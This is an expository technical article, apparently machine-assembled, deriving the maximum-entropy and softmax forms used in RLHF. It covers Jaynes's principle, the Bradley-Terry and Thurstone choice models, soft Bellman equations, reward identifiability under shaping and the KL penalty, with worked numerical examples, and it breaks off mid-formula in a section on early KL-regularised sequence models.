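# Maximum-Entropy Derivations in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

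## Background: preference data, policies and the maximum-entropy principle

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models, the systems behind chatbots. It suits tasks where people can recognize a good answer but cannot write down a rule for producing one. For example, most readers can pick the more helpful of two replies, even though no formula measures helpfulness.

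*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the four stages of the standard process. Developers first take a model that can already continue text and train it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The model then writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and people mark which response in each pair they prefer. The developers use these preferences to fit a reward model, which gives higher scores to responses that people would tend to choose. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the fine-tuned model.

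In this last stage, when the objective contains an entropy term or a penalty of the kind RLHF uses, the best possible policy has an exact formula. The formula can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy, which makes it possible to skip the separate reward model. Much research since 2023 starts from this result. The algebra is short and undisputed, but the assumptions behind it are less settled, and two of them look so similar when written down that readers easily mistake them for one.

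### Policy, reward, entropy, divergence

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x, the action is a response y, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The reward r(x,y) is a number that measures how good the response is.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a distribution p over a finite set of options,

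H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y).

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when all n options are equally likely. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When q is uniform over n options, KL(p‖q) = log n − H(p). Rewarding a policy for entropy is therefore the same, up to a constant, as penalising its divergence from the uniform distribution. RLHF replaces the uniform distribution with the starting model, called the reference policy π_ref.

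The logistic function turns any number into a probability:

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ(t) equals 0.5 at t = 0 and about 0.88 at t = 2, and it satisfies σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t). Its inverse is the log-odds, so if p = σ(t), then t = log(p/(1−p)).

### Jaynes's principle

Claude Shannon published his formula for entropy in 1948, for problems of communication. Holmes recounts in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Edwin Jaynes, then a graduate student in statistical mechanics, came across the work in the Princeton library and saw that physicists had been using the same expression for decades. In 1957 Jaynes proposed a general rule for assigning probabilities from incomplete knowledge: choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that meet the given constraints. He argued that any other choice would assume information that nobody has.

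Paul Penfield's 2003 MIT lecture notes, *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, include a small example. A restaurant sells a burger meal for $1, a chicken meal for $2 and a fish meal for $3, and customers pay $1.75 on average. The problem is to find the share of customers who order each meal. The shares must add up to one and the average price paid must be $1.75, which gives only two equations for three unknowns, so fish could have any share from 0 to 37.5 per cent. The distribution with the most entropy gives burgers 46.6 per cent, chicken 31.8 per cent and fish 21.6 per cent.

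Chicken sells 0.68 times as often as burgers, and fish 0.68 times as often as chicken, so each extra dollar multiplies the share by the same factor. This holds in general, and the proof needs only school calculus and a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint.

### Deriving the exponential form

Let each option y have a reward r(y), and require the average reward to equal some number R. The task is to maximise H(p) subject to Σ p(y) = 1 and Σ p(y) r(y) = R. Attach a multiplier to each constraint and add everything up:

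L = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + μ( Σ p(y) − 1 ) + λ( Σ p(y) r(y) − R ).

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to every p(y) is zero:

−log p(y) − 1 + μ + λ r(y) = 0.

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = e^(μ−1) · e^(λ r(y)).

The factor e^(μ−1) is the same for every option, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. It must therefore be 1/Z, where Z = Σ e^(λ r(y)), and so

p(y) = exp( λ r(y) ) / Z.

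Physicists call this a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and people in machine learning call it a softmax. Z is the normalising constant, or partition function. Entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, so the solution is the unique maximum.

The constraint on the average reward fixes λ. A larger λ always gives a larger average (the rate of increase is the variance of the reward), so each R strictly between the worst and best rewards has exactly one matching λ. In the restaurant example, with price as the reward, λ is about −0.38 per dollar. It is negative because customers spend less on average than the $2 they would spend if they ordered at random.

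In physics the constrained quantity is energy, and λ, apart from a sign, is one over the temperature. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, goes through that version line by line in his online notes, *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). Reinforcement learning reaches the same place with a slightly different question. Instead of demanding a certain average reward, the designer puts a price α on entropy and maximises

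Σ p(y) r(y) + α H(p).

The same differentiation now gives r(y) − α log p(y) − α + μ = 0, where μ again belongs to the constraint that probabilities add up to one. Hence

p(y) = exp( r(y)/α ) / Z.

Comparing the two results gives λ = 1/α, where λ is the multiplier and α is the temperature. Suppose three responses have rewards 2, 1 and 0. At α = 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At α = 0.25, the top response gets 0.98. As α falls towards zero, the policy concentrates on the best response, and as α grows, it approaches a uniform distribution. Raising the required average reward by a small amount lowers the maximum entropy by λ times that amount.

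There is a way to check the result without calculus. Write p for the softmax at temperature α, and substitute log p(y) = r(y)/α − log Z into the definition of KL(q‖p). After rearranging, every distribution q satisfies

Σ q(y) r(y) + α H(q) = α log Z − α KL(q‖p).

The left side of the equation is the objective, and the right side is a constant minus a term that is never negative. The objective therefore has a maximum of α log Z, which it reaches only when q = p. For a language model, the calculation is done separately for each prompt, so the normalising constant becomes a function of the prompt, Z(x).

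Jaynes meant the maximum-entropy principle as a rule of inference, and critics such as Shalizi object to this use. Shalizi argues that the rule produces only exponential forms, while many real distributions have other shapes, and that neither logic nor probability theory requires setting expected values equal to observed averages. He also explains why the principle works in physics. If we draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those whose averages match the constraints, almost all of the remaining samples will look like the maximum-entropy distribution.

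These objections do not affect the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning. The designer writes the bonus into the objective, and the exponential form follows from optimising that objective, not from inferring a distribution from data. The objections do bear on any argument from entropy about how people choose, and RLHF requires a theory of how people choose before there are any rewards to optimise.

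### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual theory is the Bradley-Terry model. Each item i has a positive strength s_i, and i beats j with probability

s_i / (s_i + s_j).

An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a neural network, so one writes s_i = e^(r_i) and lets r_i be any number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, makes this substitution before training the reward model. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) turns the formula into σ(r_i − r_j). For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, maximum likelihood then means minimising

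−log σ( r(x,y₊) − r(x,y₋) ).

A reward model that scores the two responses equally has a loss of 0.69 on that comparison. The loss is 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response higher by 2, and 2.13 if it scores that response lower by 2.

The Bradley–Terry model predicts choices only from differences between scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, note that comparisons therefore determine the scores only up to an additive constant. In RLHF, people compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question changes no predicted choice.

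*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce based it on his choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. If someone chooses tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may make them choose both less often, but they must still choose tea twice as often as coffee. Under this axiom, the Bradley-Terry formula follows for every pair if each option's strength is defined as its probability of being chosen from the full menu.

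The axiom supports RLHF less than its fame suggests. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) points out that the axiom is trivially satisfied when there are only two options, so any increasing function of the reward difference is consistent with it. It yields the logistic function only if we assume that it would also hold for menus of three or more options, which annotators comparing pairs never see. Pairwise data alone can test only a consequence of that assumption, which the statistician I. J. Good used as his starting point in 1955. If people prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C at 6 to 1.

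### Noise in the judgement

Another argument assumes that people perceive the reward r_i as r_i + ε_i, where ε_i is a random error, and choose whichever option looks better at that moment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a class of choice models built this way. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed that the errors were normally distributed. The Bradley-Terry model results if they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of an error below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

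With s_i = e^(r_i) as before, the perceived value of item i falls below x with probability exp(−s_i e^(−x)). For i to win, its perceived value must land at some x while that of j lands lower. Adding up over all x,

P(i beats j) = ∫ s_i e^(−x) exp(−s_i e^(−x)) · exp(−s_j e^(−x)) dx.

The integrand is s_i/(s_i + s_j) times the derivative of exp(−(s_i + s_j) e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −∞ to ∞. The integral is therefore s_i/(s_i + s_j).

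Hamilton and colleagues report a rationale that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967 for using the Gumbel distribution. It assumes that a sensation arises from a great many small stimuli. If a person registers their average, the sensation is roughly normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If a person registers the largest one, the sensation follows an extreme-value distribution, which is the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus. It is hard to believe that anyone reading two chatbot replies registers only the largest stimulus. The choice rarely matters much, though, because the two models usually give very similar fits, as Hamilton and colleagues observe. The Gumbel assumption seems mainly a convenience, since it gives a formula without an integral.

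### Maximum entropy from expected wins

The other route goes through Jaynes. Robert Henery found it in 1986 and Harry Joe, apparently unaware of Henery's work, gave a fuller account in 1988. Take a set of items in which people have compared i with j on m_ij occasions, and let w_i be the number of comparisons that i won. Look for probabilities p_ij, with p_ji = 1 − p_ij, under which every item's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

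Σ_j m_ij p_ij = w_i for every i.

Many sets of probabilities will do. Choose the one with the most total entropy. A single comparison that one side wins with probability p has entropy h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p), so the quantity to maximise, with a multiplier λ_i for each item's constraint, is

Σ_{i<j} m_ij h(p_ij) + Σ_i λ_i ( Σ_j m_ij p_ij − w_i ).

Each p_ij appears in the entropy once and in two of the constraints, with a plus sign in the one for i and, through p_ji = 1 − p_ij, with a minus sign in the one for j. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by m_ij leaves

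−log( p_ij / (1−p_ij) ) + λ_i − λ_j = 0,

which is to say p_ij = σ(λ_i − λ_j). This is the Bradley-Terry model, and the multipliers are the rewards. The restaurant had one constraint on an average and needed one multiplier, whereas a tournament has a constraint for each item and so a multiplier for each item.

The condition on wins also follows from maximum likelihood. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with respect to r_i to zero gives the same equation, in which expected wins equal actual wins. Maximum likelihood and maximising entropy under Henery's constraint therefore give the same numbers if every item has its own reward. With separate rewards, an RLHF response that appears in a single comparison and wins it would get an infinite reward, so developers instead use a network that shares its parameters across all responses. With shared parameters, only certain weighted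 sums of the equations hold.

The derivation proves little about people, because other choice models can be derived in the same way. *Majorization, Entropy and Paired Comparisons* (Joe, 1988) shows that Thurstone's model is also a maximum-entropy model, and *To stay discovered* (Aldous and Kolesnik, 2018) gets a model with Cauchy-distributed noise by replacing Shannon's entropy with a different function. The same three-line derivation can produce any smooth increasing curve in place of σ, if the "entropy" is a function whose derivative is the negative of the curve's inverse function. The argument therefore singles out the logistic function only if one has already chosen Shannon's entropy. Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy had much application to choice.

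### The person's temperature and the policy's

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies maximum entropy to the person more directly. It models someone who picks an option with probability proportional to exp(k·r), where r is the option's reward and k is a coefficient of rationality. (Many papers call this coefficient β, the letter that RLHF also uses for the weight on the KL penalty.) At k = 0 the person chooses at random, and when k is large they almost always choose the best option. For two options the formula reduces to σ(k(r₁ − r₂)), the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable slope. Jeon and colleagues justify this model as the maximum-entropy distribution for a "satisficing" person, whose choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average.

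That works well for long menus. With two options, though, the average reward already fixes both probabilities, so there is nothing left to maximise. If the better option is ahead by Δ and the average shortfall is ε, the person picks the worse one with probability ε/Δ. With ε = 0.2, that probability is 20 per cent at Δ = 1, which gives k = 1.39, and 10 per cent at Δ = 2, which gives k = 1.10. A constant shortfall therefore makes k vary between pairs, whereas reward models normally assume one k for all pairs. An account based on effort fits that assumption better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) records a justification in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best. If each unit of precision takes the same energy for every pair, k is also the same for every pair.

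The constant k describes, or is supposed to describe, annotators, while the temperature α in the policy's objective is a setting that a developer picks. A person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(k(r₁ − r₂)). When a policy trained with an entropy bonus produces one of these two responses, it produces response 1 with probability σ((r₁ − r₂)/α). The two expressions agree only if k = 1/α. If k = 1, α = 0.1 and the reward gap is 0.5, annotators choose the better response 62 per cent of the time, and the policy favours it over the other by more than 99 to 1. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a theorem under which fitting a policy to comparisons recovers the entropy-regularised optimum, and it similarly requires the entropy coefficient to match a particular ratio of the method's other constants.

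Comparison data determine only the product of k and the reward, as Pitis notes, because doubling every reward and halving k leaves every predicted choice probability unchanged. The usual convention sets k to 1, which scales reward by how consistently annotators choose, so a reward gap of 1 means that they split about 2.7 to 1. A developer's temperature has meaning only relative to that scale. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead lets k vary, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less in fitting the reward.

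Either assumption can be dropped without dropping the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) writes them separately, with a general noise distribution for the annotators, of which the Gumbel is one case, and a separate objective for the policy. Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise changes the fitted rewards but not the formula for the best policy given those rewards. Removing the entropy term makes the best policy put all its probability on the top-scoring response, but it doesn't affect how accurately the Bradley-Terry model describes people.

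The Bradley-Terry model and the entropy bonus are also open to different kinds of criticism. The Bradley-Terry model is an empirical claim and can be false. For example, it cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An entropy bonus is a design choice, so a criticism of it has to show that it produces a bad policy. Pitis, who derives the softmax policy from axioms about what an agent should do, gives an example of how that can happen. Luce's axiom, by contrast, was about what people do. In Pitis's example, a language model has eleven candidate responses of equal reward, ten of them paraphrases of one another and the eleventh different in substance. The entropy-regularised optimum gives all eleven the same probability, so the repeated answer gets 91 per cent in total and the distinct one 9 per cent. Under a KL penalty, equal rewards would leave the candidates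 in whatever proportions the starting model gave them.

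## Entropy in sequential decisions, 2006 to 2018

The softmax formula derived above covers a single choice with an immediate reward. In many problems, an agent makes a series of choices, and each one changes what it can do later. For example, a driver who joins a motorway cannot turn off until the next exit. Between 2006 and 2018, researchers in control theory, robotics and machine learning found that the softmax formula still holds at every step, as long as the reward of an action includes what the agent can expect to gain afterwards.

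### Markov decision processes

The standard model of sequential decision problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability p(s′|s,a) that this action leads to state s′. A reward t steps in the future is weighted by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

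The value V^π(s) is that expected sum when the agent starts in state s and follows policy π. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) V^π(s′).

The advantage, A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's average in state s. V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over actions drawn from π, so the advantages average to zero under π.

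An asterisk marks the values of the best policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V*(s) is the largest of the Q*(s,a), a relation known as the Bellman equation. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative advantage. An agent loses nothing by always taking the best action, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that this choice does not vary smoothly with the reward. A tiny change in one reward can switch the agent from one action to another.

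### Passive dynamics and taxi routes

In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, removed the maximum from Bellman's equation by changing what the agent controls. His agent has no list of actions. It starts from the probabilities p_ij with which a system would move from state i to state j if left alone, and it may replace them with others, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old. It also pays a cost q(i) for each state it visits. If v(i) is the lowest expected total cost from state i, a Lagrange multiplier gives the best transition probabilities:

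p_ij exp(−v(j)) / Σ_k p_ik exp(−v(k)).

This has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty in RLHF, a reference distribution times an exponential, divided by a normalising constant. Substituting it back into Bellman's equation and writing z(i) = exp(−v(i)) gives

z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p_ij z(j).

The equation is linear in z, so it can be solved with linear algebra. Todorov used it to express the shortest-path problem on a network as an eigenvalue problem.

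Two years later, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) also derived an exponential distribution, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from behaviour and trying to infer the reward behind it. They used GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model had to match the drivers' average use of different kinds of road and turn. Many distributions over routes do that, so they used Jaynes's principle to choose one. As in the restaurant example, the resulting distribution is exponential. A route's probability is proportional to exp(its total reward), and the multipliers on the constraints are the reward weights.

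On held-out trips, the route model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that picked the fastest route scored 72.4 per cent, and a junction model, which applied a softmax to ordinary Q* values at each junction, scored 77.3 per cent. The route model's gain over the junction model is small but statistically significant. The two models also divide probability among routes differently. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good and two of them share their first road. The route model gives each route a probability of one third. The junction model splits evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

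### Why the entropy has to be causal

On a road map, every turn has a known result. When actions have random results, the entropy of a trajectory has two parts. Leaving aside the starting state, it is

Σ_t H(a_t | everything up to s_t) + Σ_t H(s_{t+1} | everything up to a_t),

where H(· | ·) is the average entropy that remains once the quantities after the bar are known. The first sum comes from the agent's choices and the second from chance. An agent that maximises the total therefore earns credit for randomness that has nothing to do with it. Suppose that two actions have the same reward, but one of them also sets off a fair coin toss that affects nothing. The toss adds log 2 to the entropy, and the agent with the highest total takes that action two times in three.

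The taxi model avoided this particular problem. For random outcomes, it used an approximation that multiplies exp(total reward) by the probability of every chance event along the way, so each result of the coin toss gets half the weight. The approximation has a worse fault, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains. It values an action at

r(s,a) + log Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) exp(V(s′)),

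which gives great weight to the best possible outcome. Take a gamble worth +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, against a safe action worth 0. The average value of the gamble is −8, but the formula puts it at 7.7, and the resulting policy prefers it by about 2,200 to 1.

Levine traces the fault to treating the choice of actions as a problem of inference. A yes-or-no variable at each step records whether the step was "optimal", and the probability of a yes is exp(r), where r is the reward (rewards must be zero or less, which subtracting a constant ensures). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, given a yes at every step. If outcomes are certain, the result is the maximum-entropy policy. If they are random, conditioning on a yes at every step also changes the probabilities of the outcomes. Under that condition a gamble almost certainly paid off, so the resulting policy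 treats luck as something the agent can control. Levine fixes this by holding the transition probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, had reached the same remedy from information theory. They kept only the agent's part of the entropy:

H(a‖s) = Σ_t H(a_t | s_1, …, s_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

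Causal entropy lets each action depend on states the agent has already seen, but not on later ones. The usual conditional entropy breaks this rule because it conditions the actions on the whole sequence of states, and later states carry information about earlier actions. With causal entropy, the gamble has a value of −8, and the policy prefers the safe action by about 3,000 to 1.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey also proved that, among all predictors that see only past states, the one with maximum causal entropy has the smallest worst-case log loss over all behaviours that match the observed averages. They tested the method on five imperfect flights of a simulated helicopter. An earlier method, which looked for a cost function that would make the flights optimal, produced a poor controller because no such function matched the data. The causal-entropy controller did better than the demonstrations.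 *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the causal-entropy principle to very large populations of interacting agents.

### The soft Bellman equations

With a price α on causal entropy, the agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t γ^t [ r(s_t,a_t) + α H(π(·|s_t)) ].

The solution comes from working backwards. At the last step there is no future, so the problem is the single choice already solved: the best policy is a softmax of the rewards, and the best achievable total is α log Σ_a exp(r(s,a)/α). Call that total V*(s). One step earlier, an action earns its reward and then leads to a state whose worth is known. Define

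Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

The agent must now choose probabilities π(a|s) to maximise Σ_a π(a|s) Q*(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)). This is the single-choice problem again, with Q* in place of r. The identity used earlier to check the softmax without calculus says that, for any π, this sum equals

V*(s) − α KL( π(·|s) ‖ π*(·|s) ),

where

V*(s) = α log Σ_a exp( Q*(s,a)/α ),

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s))/α ).

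The KL term vanishes only at π = π*, so π* is the best policy at this step and V*(s) is the value it achieves. The same argument applies to each earlier step in turn. The definition of Q* and the formula for V* are called the soft Bellman equations.

A process that never ends has no last step to start from. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, proved that repeatedly applying the two equations to any bounded initial guess converges to Q* and V*. They built a learning algorithm, soft Q-learning, on this result and used it to train simulated swimming and walking robots. The robots' actions are continuous, so the equations need an integral in place of the sum.

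The word "soft" refers to the formula for V*. With n actions, V*(s) lies between the largest Q*(s,a) and that value plus α log n, and it becomes the ordinary maximum as α falls to zero. The extra amount is a bonus for having choices. In the example of the three equally good routes, with α = 1, γ = 1 and a reward of zero for every route, the junction where two routes divide has a soft value of log 2, or about 0.69. The two actions at the first junction therefore have Q* values of about 0.69 and 0. The policy takes the shared road with probability 2/3, and each route has probability 1/3, as in the taxi model. The rival model gave a different answer because ordinary Q* values do not reflect how many good options lie ahead.

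### The advantage is a log-probability

Write A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) for the soft advantage. Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s).

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) credits the identity to Ziebart's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), and uses it to train policies on human preferences. Work from 2024 applies it to the individual tokens of a language model. The identity pairs each policy that gives every action nonzero probability with exactly one soft advantage function. A function A* can be a soft advantage only if exp(A*/α) sums to one over the actions in every state.

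For a numerical example, take one state with two actions, Q* = (1, 0) and α = 1. Then

- V* = log(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.313
- A* ≈ (−0.313, −1.313)
- π* ≈ (0.731, 0.269)

Both advantages are negative, even for the better action. This always happens with a finite set of actions, because the logarithm of a probability below one is negative. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same Q* would give V* = 1 and advantages of 0 and −1.

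The average also differs. Under π*, the average soft advantage is

Σ_a π*(a|s) A*(s,a) = α Σ_a π*(a|s) log π*(a|s) = −α H(π*(·|s)).

In the example, the average advantage under the policy is 0.731 × (−0.313) + 0.269 × (−1.313) ≈ −0.582, which is the negative of the policy's entropy. This is because V* includes the entropy bonus for the current step, and Q* does not, because the agent has already chosen its action. The average Q* is 0.731, and adding the entropy of 0.582 gives V*, 1.313. A result from ordinary reinforcement learning that relies on advantages averaging zero therefore needs checking before anyone applies it in the maximum-entropy setting.

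Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, rearranged the identity into a test of optimality. When each action has one certain result s′,

V*(s) − γ V*(s′) = r(s,a) − α log π*(a|s).

This holds for every action, however bad. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the corresponding equation, V*(s) − γV*(s′) = r(s,a), holds only for the best actions. If one writes the equation for each step of a sequence, multiplies the second by γ, the third by γ² and so on, and adds them up, the values in the middle cancel:

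V*(s_1) − γ^{t−1} V*(s_t) = Σ_{i=1}^{t−1} γ^{i−1} [ r(s_i,a_i) − α log π*(a_i|s_i) ].

Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse: if a policy and a value function satisfy the one-step equation for every state and action, both are optimal. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, adjusts a policy and a value function to shrink the squared difference between the equation's two sides. Because the equation holds along any path, the algorithm can learn from old trajectories from a different policy. When outcomes are random, the equation holds on average over the next state, so squaring the difference for a single sampled outcome gives a biased estimate of the error.

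### With a reference policy

For RLHF the useful version has a KL penalty, which charges the agent β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) at each step on average. Splitting the logarithm shows that this is an entropy bonus with temperature β plus an extra reward of β log π_ref(a|s). The derivation above therefore applies with r + β log π_ref in place of r. If Q* continues to stand for the action value without the extra term for the current step, the results are

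V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s,a)/β ),

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( A*(s,a)/β ),

and hence A*(s,a) = β log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ). If there is only one step, Q* is the reward itself and V* is β log Z. Nachum's group adapted path consistency to this setting as well, in an algorithm called Trust-PCL that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes.

Adding a reference policy changes the sign of the average advantage. If Q* is still (1, 0), β = 1, and the reference policy chooses the two actions with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, then V* is about 0.295, the trained policy π* is (0.405, 0.595), and the advantages are 0.705 and −0.295. An advantage is now positive whenever the trained policy takes an action more often than the reference policy does. The average advantage under π* is β KL(π*‖π_ref), which is 0.109 here and is never negative.

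### Recovering the reward from the policy

If a policy is optimal for some reward, one can ask which reward it is. Substituting the definition of Q* into the identity A* = α log π* gives

r(s,a) = α log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) V*(s′).

Someone who watches the agent for long enough learns π* and the transition probabilities, but not V*. Cao and colleagues proved that, for any policy that gives every action positive probability and any function v of the state, replacing V* with v in the formula gives a reward for which that policy is optimal and v is its soft value.

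With this reward, r(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′|s,a) v(s′) equals α log π*(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the soft Bellman formula gives α log Σ_a π*(a|s) exp(v(s)/α), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to one. So v solves the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is below one. The number of free parameters also matches. With n states and k actions, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy accounts for n(k−1) of them, since the probabilities in each state must add up to one, and the values of v account for the other n.

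This freedom already had a name in reinforcement learning. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied what happens when a designer picks any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except at the ends. The total changes by −Φ of the starting state, plus an end term that vanishes in the long run, and no choice of actions can affect either. They proved that this potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It doesn't change the soft-optimal policy either, because V* and Q* both fall by Φ(s) and their difference stays the same. Conversely, by the result of Cao and colleagues, any two rewards r(s,a) with the same soft-optimal policy differ by shaping.

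In a single-step problem, shaping adds an arbitrary constant to all rewards in a given state. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot determine this constant. Over several steps, shaping can move reward from one time step to another. Suppose an agent enters either a left or a right room and then leaves. Reward A gives it 1 for leaving the left room, and reward B gives it 1 for entering the left room. All other rewards are zero. With α = 1 and no discounting, the agent goes left 73 per cent of the time under either reward, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one it has. Shaping with Φ = 1 in the left room and 0 elsewhere turns A into B.

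Swapping the rooms distinguishes the two rewards, because an agent with reward A will now go right 73 per cent of the time, while an agent with reward B will still go left. Changing the discount factor also distinguishes them. At γ = 0.5, the delayed payment is worth half as much, and the agent with reward A goes left only 62 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that policies for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition for two environments to be "sufficiently different", which is that no nontrivial change to the reward counts as shaping in both.

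Restricting the form of the reward can also help identify it. Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, recover a unique cost from a single policy in Todorov's model, where costs depend only on the state and there are far fewer unknowns. More general rewards are harder to identify. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, let the reward depend on the outcome s′ as well as on the action. This adds a further ambiguity, because only the average reward over outcomes affects behaviour. For example, an action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise is indistinguishable from one that gives 1 every time.

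Skalse and colleagues argue that such ambiguity is harmful only if it affects the reward's intended use. Rewards that differ only by shaping give the same policy in the same environment, so any of them can be used to train a policy there. They may give different policies after the rooms have changed places, so the choice among them matters for predicting behaviour after the change. These results all assume that the observer knows α. If α is unknown, the scale of the reward is also unknown, as it is for comparison data when k is unknown.

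### Estimating the reward from data

The identifiability theorems assume perfect knowledge of the policy, but in practice an observer sees only a limited number of actions. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) worked out how fast the error falls as the data grow. Because shaping leaves many candidate rewards, they chose to estimate the one with the smallest mean square over the states and actions that the expert visits. In the two-action example, treated as a single step, this gives rewards of about 0.269 and −0.731. The rewards differ by 1, as they should, and the added constant makes the expert's average reward zero.

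Their method fits a policy to the expert's actions by maximum likelihood, takes α times its logarithm as a first estimate of the reward, and then uses least squares to choose the shaping term. The last step does little damage: apart from a logarithmic factor, it does not magnify the error in the fitted policy. If states have d dimensions and the expert's Q* has smoothness m (roughly, m derivatives), the squared error after N observations falls like

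N^(−2m/(2m+d)),

ignoring logarithms. They also proved that no method can improve on this rate in general, even one that knows the shaping term. For m = 2 and d = 4, halving the squared error takes about four times as much data. For d = 20 it takes about 64 times as much.

These bounds require every action to have at least some minimum probability because the reward depends on the logarithm of the probability, through the identity A* = α log π*. An observer sees little evidence about actions the expert rarely takes and could easily mistake a probability of 0.001 for 0.0001, which would shift the estimated reward by 2.3α.

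## The KL penalty in language-model training, 2017 to 2022

The KL penalty came to sequence models from control theory, and one of its first uses there was in music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, a paper presented at a conference in 2017, started from a neural network that predicts the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered and repeated notes too often, so they turned some rules of music theory into a reward and trained the network further. Obeying the rules doesn't make a tune good, though, and training on the rules alone would overwrite what the network had learned from real melodies. They therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network, π_ref, and maximised

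E_π[r]/c − KL(π‖π_ref),

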